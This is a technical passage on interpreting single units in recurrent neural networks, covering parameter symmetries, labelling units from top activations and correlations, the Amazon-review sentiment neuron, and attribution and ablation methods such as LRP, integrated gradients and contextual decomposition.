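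Training may not pick these factors at random. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that ordinary gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling even though the network's output isn't. Two networks with identical behaviour but different scales will therefore learn differently. A penalty on large weights also favours some scales over others. Training might then make magnitudes more comparable than the symmetry argument suggests, but this would need to be shown for the particular training method, because the network's behaviour alone isn't enough to establish it.

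Tanh units can be changed in far fewer ways without affecting the network's output. Rescaling fails because doubling the input to tanh does not double the result, since $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96 while $2\tanh(1)$ is 1.52. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it leaves the output unchanged, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. The unit's weight to itself is reversed twice, so it stays the same. Reordering the units also leaves the output unchanged, provided their weights move with them.

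In general, reversing the signs of units and reordering them are the only changes that keep a tanh network's behaviour the same. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves that, under weak conditions, two continuous-time recurrent networks with the same input-output behaviour have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from sign reversals. The same holds for networks that run in discrete steps, up to reordering, and *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, by Albertini and Sontag, covers both settings. Networks without recurrence have the same symmetries. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves uniqueness up to sign and order for networks with one hidden layer, once redundant units are removed. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) studies deep networks and contrasts these symmetries with the continuous rescaling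 that ReLUs allow.

| Recurrence | Changes that preserve behaviour | What stays the same within one state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible mixing of the units | Nothing about individual units, unless the state is zero |
| ReLU | Positive rescaling of each unit; reordering | Which units are zero; standardised scores |
| Tanh | In general, only sign flips and reordering | Absolute values and their ranking |

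The ranking by magnitude in a tanh network is therefore a real property of how the network computes its outputs. This is the best case for comparing magnitudes, but even here the largest unit isn't necessarily the most salient. Unit 1 in the earlier table keeps its magnitude of 0.90 under every sign flip and reordering, but its mean also keeps its magnitude of 0.88.

The sign of a unit's activation is arbitrary in a tanh network, but LSTMVis and RNNVis both depend on it. If a unit stays at 0.8 throughout a selected phrase, LSTMVis includes it. Flipping the unit's sign puts it at −0.8, and LSTMVis then leaves it out, although the network behaves the same. RNNVis measures a cluster's change by adding its units' signed changes and taking the absolute value of the total. Two units that both rise by 0.5 give a change of 1.0, but if one has its sign flipped and stays in the same cluster, the change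 is zero. LSTMs and GRUs allow the same sign flips, because reversing the signs of the weights into a unit's candidate reverses the unit's value without changing its gates, as long as all the weights out of the unit are reversed too.

Some gated recurrent networks are closer to the ReLU case. The simplified LSTM in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* has no tanh, so multiplying the weights into a unit's candidate by 10 multiplies its state by 10, and the next layer can divide by 10 to compensate. Magnitudes in such a network need standardising before comparison. Ordinary tanh units behave similarly when they stay near zero, where $\tanh$ is almost linear. The uniqueness theorems still hold there, but a large change of scale may barely affect the network's behaviour.

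The theorems also exclude redundant units, which a trained network may well have. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists several types, including constant neurons, whose incoming weights are all zero. In a recurrent tanh network, a unit with no incoming weights and a large bias would have the same high activation at every step. Deleting it and adding its fixed contribution to the biases of the units and outputs that receive input from it would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Sorting by magnitude would still put this unit at or near the top of almost every list. Its standardised score is undefined because its standard deviation is zero.

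## Finding out which feature a unit tracks

After ranking the units in one state, someone still has to find out what the top unit tracks before calling any feature salient. Researchers have watched a unit's value while the network reads a text, collected the inputs that excite it most, correlated its value with features that people have annotated, and fitted a threshold that turns the value into a yes-or-no answer. These methods all follow one unit across many inputs, which largely avoids the problem of scale, so most errors come from the choice of examples and units.

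### Watching units by eye

Many of the classic labels come from text that Karpathy and colleagues coloured by activation. Besides the quotation and comment cells, they found one whose value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Some cells turned on inside the parentheses after an "if", and others became more active as the code's indentation deepened.

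The quotation cell that stayed on for about 230 characters is the most impressive of these, because error gradients reached back at most 100 characters during training and so could never directly connect the two ends of such a long quotation. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell learned from quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step, so a cell that can hold its value from step 50 to step 51 can also hold it from step 150 to step 151. The cell's behaviour on the long quotation also makes its label more convincing, since a cell that had only learned how long a typical short quotation lasts would have switched off too early.

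The line-length cell shows a problem with reading salience from magnitude. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes position units in the same study as positive at the beginning, neutral in the middle and negative towards the end. Such a unit's magnitude is large at both ends and close to zero halfway, so sorting by magnitude would drop position from the list in the middle of every line, even though a value of zero indicates the middle as exactly as 0.9 indicates the start.

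Karpathy and colleagues picked their examples by eye. A few clear examples were enough for their aim, which was to show that interpretable cells exist in networks trained on real text. But they didn't report how many cells they looked at, or how often the quotation cell is on outside quotations and off inside them. Someone who sees that cell at 0.92 in a new hidden state needs those error rates to judge how strongly the value indicates that the text is inside a quotation.

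A short plot can also suggest inaccurate labels. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, plotted four of the 500 LSTM units in a network that completes database queries. At the start of one query, unit 12 seemed to dip at spaces and unit 86 to rise at them, while unit 97 tended to be active within the words "FROM" and "table". Sellam and colleagues call these observations guesses. Unit 86's five highest activations were at full stops as well as spaces, so "space" was too narrow a label even for this part of the query.

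### The inputs that excite a unit most

A researcher can avoid scanning plots by running the network over a large text, sorting the steps by one unit's activation, and looking at the inputs at the top few. The text needs no annotations, but a person or, often now, a language model has to name what these inputs have in common. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most automated labelling to a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues, in which GPT-4 described the units of the older model GPT-2 from their top inputs. To score a description, GPT-4 then used it to predict the unit's activations.

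Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, labelled units by hand. They trained a character-level LSTM with one layer of 256 units on Wikipedia text and recorded the five inputs that produced the largest absolute activation in each unit. The patterns in about 40 units, or one in six, seemed meaningful to them, and they described three of these units.

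Five examples can fit more than one interpretation. The top five inputs of what Kementchedjhieva and Lopez called the punctuation unit are all closing brackets or full stops, but they also all come straight after a year, as in "in 1921." The unit might track closing punctuation in general or only the ends of dates, and these examples fit both. Another unit peaked after strings such as "introdu" and "concentra", and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez concluded that it detects places where "-ion" or one of its variants is likely to follow.

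Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found the word unit the most interesting. It often peaked at the ends of words, and also after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". They thought the unit might mark the end of a familiar string, or it might predict that a space comes next. They preferred the first explanation because the unit did not peak at a closing bracket, where a space usually follows, and because its correlation with the model's predicted probability of a space was only 0.08 over the whole training text. Someone who saw only the top inputs could easily have chosen the second explanation.

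The low correlation is better evidence against the space label than for the word label. In ordinary text, a space usually follows a complete word, so a unit that reliably marked complete words should correlate somewhat with the probability of a space. Correlating the unit with annotated word endings would test the word label more directly.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a second network to split words into meaningful parts, using the language model's weights to process the text. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) was 68.9 at boundaries where a word could also have ended, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 at other boundaries, as in "dis+like". This suggests that the language model recognises strings that look like words. But the second network received the whole hidden state, so the result doesn't show that the word unit holds this information.

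The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can make it look more specialised than it is. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* describes a supposed "horse racing" unit that turned out to respond to racing in general when researchers generated new contexts for it. The label can also be wrong. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which deals with vision networks, describes a unit that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" because cats often appear in cartons. It recommends adding images that resemble the top ones but barely activate the unit, and finds that a vision-language model then proposes more specific labels. For the punctuation unit, a good contrast would be a full stop after an ordinary word.

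People can find a convincing pattern even when there is nothing special about the unit. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that scored highest on coordinates of BERT's final layer, and on random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. They found patterns in only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere. The result is partly explained by BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. The review notes that the study gives no confidence intervals, but with percentages this close, a convincing label is little evidence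 that a coordinate is a meaningful unit.

The labels also depended on the text. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible labels, one from each of three corpora. Similarly, a label found for a recurrent network's unit using Wikipedia text may not hold when the network reads source code.

Some units respond to more than one feature, and the top inputs may show only the strongest. Suppose a unit reaches 0.95 inside quotations and 0.7 inside comments. Its five highest activations will all come from quotations, so someone who then sees it at 0.7 inside a comment will conclude that the network weakly represents a quotation. *Circuit Insights* describes a 2025 method that samples from the top 1% of activations, sorts the inputs into five clusters by meaning and writes a separate description for each. This would find the comments only if some of them were in the top 1%.

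Checking a finished label against the top inputs repeats the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that when people rate whether a unit's top inputs match its label, they measure only recall, which here means the share of the unit's high activations where the feature is present. Precision is the share of inputs with the feature that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs with both the feature and a high activation, divided by the number with at least one of them. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

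| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to dogs and cats, recall gives the label "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same score. A label that is too narrow or too broad can mislead someone reading a hidden state. With the label "dog", they could mistake a high value caused by a cat for a sign of a dog. With the label "animal", they could take a low value to mean that there is no animal, even when the picture shows a bear. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also objects that ratings of top inputs ignore a unit's lower activations, and instead correlates labels with activations across all inputs.

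### Correlating units with annotated features

To correlate a unit with a feature, a researcher needs a value for the feature at every step. Sellam and colleagues call the program that supplies these values a hypothesis function. For the database keyword "SELECT", it gives 1 for each of the six letters and 0 everywhere else. If $y_t$ is the value of the feature at step $t$ and there are $n$ steps, the correlation with unit $i$ is

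$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{(h_{t,i}-\mu_i)(y_t-\mu_y)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_y}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are again means and standard deviations. This uses every step, including those where the unit is quiet. It also standardises the unit, so a unit that only moves between 0 and 0.05 can correlate perfectly with a feature. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the unit's values will be large enough to appear near the top of a sorted list.

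The researcher has to decide exactly what to annotate. For a pair of parentheses, Sellam and colleagues describe one function that is 1 from the opening parenthesis to the closing one, and another that is 1 only at the two parentheses. A unit that follows one function may correlate poorly with the other, although both seem to mean "parentheses". If nobody has annotated the feature a unit tracks, the unit will get the label of whatever annotated feature happens to occur alongside it.

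Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways to score a label. They deleted half of the correct annotations at random in one test and added wrong ones in another, since a good score should fall in both cases. Only Pearson correlation (the formula above), cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the feature was among the measures that failed. This score barely changes when half the annotations of a rare feature are deleted at random, because the average over the remaining half stays about the same and the deleted cases are too few to change the average over everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, and they also insist on scoring a label on different data from the data that suggested it.

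Testing many units and keeping the best match can produce false positives, whichever measure is used. A network with 500 units and a list of 100 features gives 50,000 correlations. If the significance test has a false positive rate of 1%, about 500 of them will pass even if no unit tracks any of the features. Sellam and colleagues warn about this problem and note that most analyses either skip verification or use their own method of verifying results.

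The best correlation also rises with the number of units. With 100 independent observations and no real relationship, a single correlation is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The largest of 64 such correlations is typically about 0.25 in absolute value, and the largest of 4,096 is about 0.36. The steps in a text, however, aren't independent. Ten thousand characters of code may contain only 20 comments, and a slowly drifting unit can line up with 20 comments by chance much more easily than with ten thousand separate events.

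In *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) trained word-level LSTMs with 64 units in many languages and correlated every hidden unit, gate and memory cell with the length of the input so far. They reported only the best correlation for each type of component. They found no hidden unit or gate with a strong correlation, although some memory cells seemed to follow length. Choosing the best of 64 correlations overstates how closely the memory cells follow length, but it makes the lack of a strong correlation among the hidden units and gates more convincing.

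Qian and colleagues also gave two hidden units grammatical labels from plots. One responded strongly to function words such as "a". It still responded when they shuffled the sentence, which suggests that it tracks the words themselves rather than sentence structure. The other seemed to be active for prepositions only when they did not form a phrase with the preceding verb. But in the plotted sentence, the prepositions that form a phrase with a verb are "up" and "over", and the others are different words, such as "in", "with" and "for", so the unit might respond to only some of these words, whatever their role. A better test would use the same word in both roles, such as "in" in "check it in" and "lives in the central area".

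Sellam and colleagues built a general version of such a test into their tool. It keeps the beginning of an input fixed and replaces one symbol in two ways, only one of which changes the feature. To test whether a unit tracks conjunctions, the tool might replace "and" in "He watched Rick and Morty" with "or", and then with "chicken". If the unit does track conjunctions, its activation should change more for "chicken". A correlation over natural text can't hold the preceding input constant in this way.

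### The sentiment unit

A well-known unit in a recurrent network tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. This variant learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials. They then ran the network over other texts, applied $\tanh$ to the final cell state for each text, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the resulting 4,096 values. The output gate does not affect these values, so the classifier could use information that the gate would have hidden in $h_t$.

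Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit by its weight in a classifier, which required labelled reviews to train, and not by the size of its activations relative to other units. They trained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and looking into this led the researchers to the sentiment unit.

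A histogram of the unit's final values on IMDB film reviews has two peaks, one mostly from positive reviews and one mostly from negative ones. This is good evidence that the unit follows sentiment across reviews, but it doesn't show whether the unit's value is large or small compared with the other 4,095 units in the same state. Radford and colleagues also coloured six reviews by the unit's value at each character, which showed the value changing with the sentiment of the passage. They drew the six at random from a set of 100 high-contrast reviews, so the pattern is probably less clear in an average review.

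They then fitted a threshold to the unit, classifying reviews on one side as positive and on the other as negative. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units and 94.09% for the best published system at the time. The classification depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls, so the unit would score the same if it took only two values. Reading salience from magnitudes assumes that a value of 0.9 means stronger sentiment than a value of 0.5, and the 92.30% accuracy is not evidence for that.

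Radford and colleagues concluded from the gap of 0.58 points that a single number represents almost all the information the model keeps about sentiment. This is reasonable if it means that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but those units could still carry much of the same information. If ten units all held the same perfect copy of a feature, any one of them would classify perfectly, so using all ten would do no better and deleting one would lose nothing. Testing whether the information exists elsewhere requires removing the sentiment unit and measuring how well the rest classify.

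Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the weights that Radford and colleagues had released. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit and one on the sentiment unit alone. Their test data came from two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR), a set of customer reviews (CR) and the full-length IMDB reviews. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

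| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On all four datasets, the other 4,095 units together did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit came closest to matching the full set of units on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, where the gap was 0.82 points. On the other three datasets, the gap was at least 3 points. The 0.11-point improvement on SST without the unit probably isn't meaningful, because it would be about two sentences in a test set of 2,000.

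Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. Some other single units also came close to it. This shows that sentiment information is widespread in the network, but one unit that roughly matches a hundred random ones is still exceptional. Donnelly and Roegiest then retrained the network and found another strongly predictive unit, this time with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. The original unit was therefore not a fluke of one training run. The signs of LSTM units are arbitrary, so researchers have to work out a label such as "positive means favourable" again for every trained network.

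These results show that the sentiment unit predicts sentiment very well, but that the network also encodes sentiment elsewhere. Neither result shows how much the network itself relies on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's input, after the network had processed the whole text with the unit in place. By then, other units may have picked up information from it through the hidden state. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites the study as showing that removing the unit barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment, which slightly overstates the result.

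The result also depends on whether the classifier is retrained after the removal. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new one each time, so it could find the same information in other units. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a sentiment direction from the activations of three large language models, but kept a classifier trained on the original activations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions barely changed it. The old classifier depended on that direction, but a retrained one might have recovered much of the loss. The two studies used different kinds of network, but both results could occur in the same one.

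The label "sentiment of the review" also needs qualifying, because a strongly positive value at the end of a review may reflect its last few words more than the whole review. Radford and colleagues described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment and suspected that their model concentrated on the last few sentences of a document. Donnelly and Roegiest tested the final cell state as a whole by adding one word to the end of each test text. Accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". One added word barely affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced it to 50.30%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the most recent text. When they instead averaged the cell state over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word.

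## Testing whether a large value affects the output

A unit can follow a feature closely without affecting the network's output. Even a large value adds almost nothing to the output if the unit's readout weight is close to zero. Researchers test whether a value affects the output by either calculating its effect from the weights or changing the value and measuring how the output changes.

### Direct contributions

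With a linear readout, the output at step $t$ is

$$y_t = b + \sum_i w_i\, h_{t,i}$$

and the direct contribution of unit $i$ is $w_i h_{t,i}$, its weight times its value. Here are the four units from the earlier example with readout weights added:

| Unit | Activation | Mean | Readout weight | Direct contribution | Contribution measured from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
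| 2 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 1.0 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The order of the units by size of direct contribution is 2, 4, 3, 1. Unit 1 contributes least despite having the largest activation, and unit 4 comes second despite having the smallest. Measuring each contribution from the unit's mean, as $w_i(h_{t,i}-\mu_i)$, changes the order to 2, 3, 4, 1. Neither order matches the ranking by standardised score, which does not depend on the readout.

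The direct contributions show which units make up the current output, but contributions measured from the mean are normally better for finding what the network is responding to right now, because they show why this output differs from the network's average output. Unit 4 adds 0.40 at this step, but it adds 0.32 on average, so most of its contribution is a constant that could just as well be part of the bias $b$.

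In a network with several outputs, each unit makes a separate contribution to each output. If a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, only the differences between scores matter. A unit that adds 0.40 to the score of every class has no effect on the prediction, so it makes more sense to look at the difference between a unit's contributions to two particular classes.

Most of a trained network's activity can lie along directions (weighted combinations of units) that barely affect its output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained one recurrent network with small readout weights and another with large ones to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. They tried to reconstruct each network's output from the two directions along which its hidden state varied most. The $R^2$ was 0.99 for the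 network with small readout weights and 0.005 for the one with large readout weights. The second network needed eight directions for an $R^2$ above 0.9, although five covered 90% of the variation in its hidden state.

The reason lies in how the size of the output depends on the state. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the readout weights and the hidden state, then

$$y = \rho\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

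Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, and a network that has to stay stable under noise can't keep its hidden state very small. With large weights, it can then avoid an oversized output only by making $\rho$ small, so that the state varies mostly in directions that don't affect the output. They found the same pattern across five tasks from neuroscience. They measured variation over time rather than the size of single units within one state, but their results show that the most prominent activity in a recurrent network can be almost useless for predicting its current output.

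### Effects through later states and gates

A unit with a readout weight of zero may still matter, because the hidden state also feeds into the next step. Suppose such a unit has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 5 into the output gate of another cell. That cell holds a value of 3, and its gate has a bias of −2.5. Without the first unit, the gate and the cell's hidden-state value would both be 0.08. With it, both are 0.88. The first unit therefore changes another unit's value by 0.80 one step later, even though its direct contribution to the output is zero.

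*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) describes a trained network that works much like this. The network predicted the total reward in a simple game in which coins counted only after the player had collected a moneybag. It stored whether the player had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The moneybag added nothing to the count itself, but without it the cell would not have counted the coins.

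Lin, Huang and Richards (*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, 2023) studied units that peak at a particular moment ("time cells") and units whose activity steadily rises or falls ("ramping cells"). Neuroscientists have found similar cells in animals and suspect that they keep track of time. The agents had 128 recurrent units and learned either to compare two durations or to remember a stimulus over a delay. After lesioning these cells, Lin and colleagues concluded that they contributed to performance largely through the recurrent dynamics, whichever task the agent was doing. Almost all the units in untrained networks also met the definition of a time cell, so a unit can meet it without doing anything useful.

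### Gradients and saturation

A simple way to include these indirect effects is to multiply a unit's value by the gradient of some later output $y$:

$$a_i = h_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{t,i}}$$

For an output at the same step, the gradient is $w_i$, so the method gives the direct contribution. For a later output, the chain rule carries the gradient through all the states and gates in between. The method assumes that the output changes linearly as the unit's value moves from its present level to zero.

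Gradient times value assumes that the output changes linearly with the value, and saturation breaks this assumption mainly for large values. The gradient of $\tanh(c)$ is $1-\tanh^2(c)$, which is about 0.0099 at $c=3$ and 0.99 at $c=0.1$. For two LSTM cells with these values, fully open output gates and readout weights of 1, gradient times value gives 0.03 for the large cell and 0.099 for the small one. The method therefore ranks the small cell higher, even though setting the large cell to zero would lower the output by 0.995, about ten times the 0.0997 for the small cell.

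Gates have the same problem. The gradient of a gate at 0.99 with respect to its input is 0.0099, so a unit that alone keeps the gate open gets a gradient-based score near zero.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value. For the cell at 3 and a baseline of zero, the average gradient is 0.332, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct 0.995. The baseline can be hard to choose. Murdoch, Liu and Yu applied the method to the input words of an LSTM in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), and they chose a row of full stops as the baseline only after a lot of experimentation and some correspondence with the method's creators. Numerical problems still made the scores unusable for about 6% of their Yelp reviews.

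### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the units at each stage. If $a_j$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{js}$ is its weight into a higher unit $s$, the standard rule for a weighted sum is

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\epsilon_s + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j's}}\;R_s$$

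where $R$ is relevance and $\epsilon_s$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum it is added to. Each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays the same apart from what $\epsilon_s$ and the biases absorb.

For the four units above, with no bias and $\epsilon_s=0$, the rule returns their direct contributions, which add up to −0.01 because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, every unit loses about 9% of its relevance. Cancellation is more serious further down the network, where $R_s$ may be much larger than the sum in the denominator. If two units contribute 0.60 and −0.59 to a higher unit, they receive 60 and −59 times its relevance when $\epsilon_s$ is zero.

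An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which the rule for weighted sums does not cover. For these products, Arras and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. This assumes that gates only control the flow of information and carry none themselves. They justify the choice with a first-order approximation to the product, but note that the approximation isn't exact when $\tanh$ saturates. It would be exact if a linear function or a ReLU replaced $\tanh$.

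Under the same rule, if the candidates depend only on the current input, an input from $T$ steps ago receives relevance in proportion to the value it wrote to the cell multiplied by all the forget gates since then. Its relevance therefore fades at the same rate as its value in the cell.

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with other methods on a sentiment classifier trained by Li and colleagues. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the words each method rated most relevant, and measured how fast accuracy fell. The version of LRP that gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gates did about as well as ranking words by the effect of deleting each one alone. Gradient times input did somewhat worse, and the plain gradient did worse still. Versions of LRP that gave gates a share of the relevance were barely better than deleting words at random.

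The moneybag game gave the opposite result. When LRP assigned no relevance to the gates, it did not detect the moneybag, because the moneybag affected the reward only through an input gate. The versions that assigned the gates some relevance did detect it. So no single rule is right for every network, and choosing one requires some idea of whether the gates carry information, which is part of what the method is used to find out.

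### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues took a different approach, called contextual decomposition. They choose a phrase in the input and split the whole hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$$

$\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. $W$ is the readout, so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's contribution to the final class scores. This helps in reading a hidden state because it shows how much of each unit's value comes from the phrase. For example, a unit at 0.90 might get 0.05 from the phrase and 0.85 from everything else.

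To compute the split, Murdoch and colleagues have to divide the output of each squashing function among its inputs. They do this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both inputs are 3, each gets a share of about 0.5, even though the gradient there is almost zero. The method then multiplies out the products of gates and signals, and assigns a term to $\beta$ only if it involves no other words. It doesn't split the output gate, because doing so did not improve the results. A phrase that matters because it opens an output gate will therefore get too little credit.

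In the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also compared the scores for single words with the weights of a simpler classifier that ignores word order. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. On Yelp, the correlation was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and between 0.34 and 0.56 for the other methods. Agreement with the simpler classifier supports the scores but is not conclusive, since an LSTM may well use a word differently.

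Arras and colleagues designed a harder test with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to take two numbers in a sequence and subtract the second from the first, ignoring the rest. A correct method should give scores that correlate at +1 with the first number and −1 with the second. Gradient times input came close, at 0.98 and −0.99, and so did LRP when all the relevance went to the signal. Contextual decomposition failed, although it had passed the same test for addition. Replacing an input with zeros also failed, with correlations of 0.99 and −0.69, and assigned only about a quarter of the total relevance to the two numbers that mattered. LRP did worse when the LSTMs had more cells, possibly because their gates had started storing numbers too.

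### Ablation step by step

All of these calculations depend on assumptions about how to share out credit. Ablation instead changes the value and runs the network again:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its performance.
2. Choose a unit, a replacement value and the steps at which to replace the unit's value.
3. Run the network on the same inputs with the replacement, recomputing everything that depends on the unit.
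4. Measure the change in performance, both overall and on inputs where the supposed feature matters.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen units, to see how much damage any replacement would cause.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common replacements for a unit's value: zero, its mean over a set of inputs, its original value plus random noise, and its value on a different input. With a linear readout and no later steps, setting a unit to zero removes exactly its direct contribution to the output, and setting it to its mean removes exactly the part of that contribution due to its deviation from the mean. The output changes by 0.09 when unit 1 is set to zero and by 0.002 when it is set to its mean.

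The replacement can also create a state that the network never normally enters. Zero is 17.6 standard deviations below unit 1's mean, so any damage from setting it to zero may only show that the rest of the network works badly with such an unusual value. The mean can be just as unusual. If a unit is at 0.95 inside quotations and −0.95 outside them, and the two are equally common, its mean is zero, a value it almost never takes. Using the unit's value from another input avoids this problem, at least for one unit at a time. But if both inputs are inside quotations, the value stays at 0.95 and the ablation can't show whether the unit matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, therefore draws replacements from 15 other prompts.

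The replacement value can change the results considerably. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that image classifiers lost significantly more accuracy when units were replaced with their means than with zero. Those networks used ReLUs, which normally output zero when off, so the result may not hold for tanh units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing activations in large language models with zero, the mean or values from other inputs gave similar results.

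In an LSTM, the effect of an ablation also depends on whether it changes the hidden state or the cell state. Setting a unit's hidden value to zero for one step removes that value from the readout and from the next step's gates, but the cell value remains and can affect the hidden state again a step later. Setting the cell value to zero erases the stored information. Researchers who want to remove a unit's influence completely have to replace its value at every step.

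Some studies deliberately remove less. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues set units to zero only after an LSTM encoder had read the whole source sentence, before a second LSTM produced the translation. This measures how much the second LSTM uses those units, but misses any effect they had on other units' values during encoding. Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment unit removed even less, because it took the unit out of only the input to a separate classifier. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) treats ablation in a classifier and ablation in the original network as different experiments, which is sensible because only the second can show what the original network relies on.

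### How redundancy hides a unit's role

If an ablation has no effect, the unit may still be doing something that other units also do. Suppose two units each add 3 to the input of a tanh unit, which then has a value of 0.99999. Removing either one only lowers the value to 0.995, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both lowers the value to zero.

Dropout can encourage this kind of duplication. It randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies of its information. Consistent with this, their networks trained with dropout barely lost accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised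 random labels than in networks trained on correct ones.

In a language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit that separated function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. But removing from the layer's output the whole direction that carried this distinction had 148 times the effect of removing a random direction of the same length. The single-unit ablation alone would have suggested that the model barely used the distinction.

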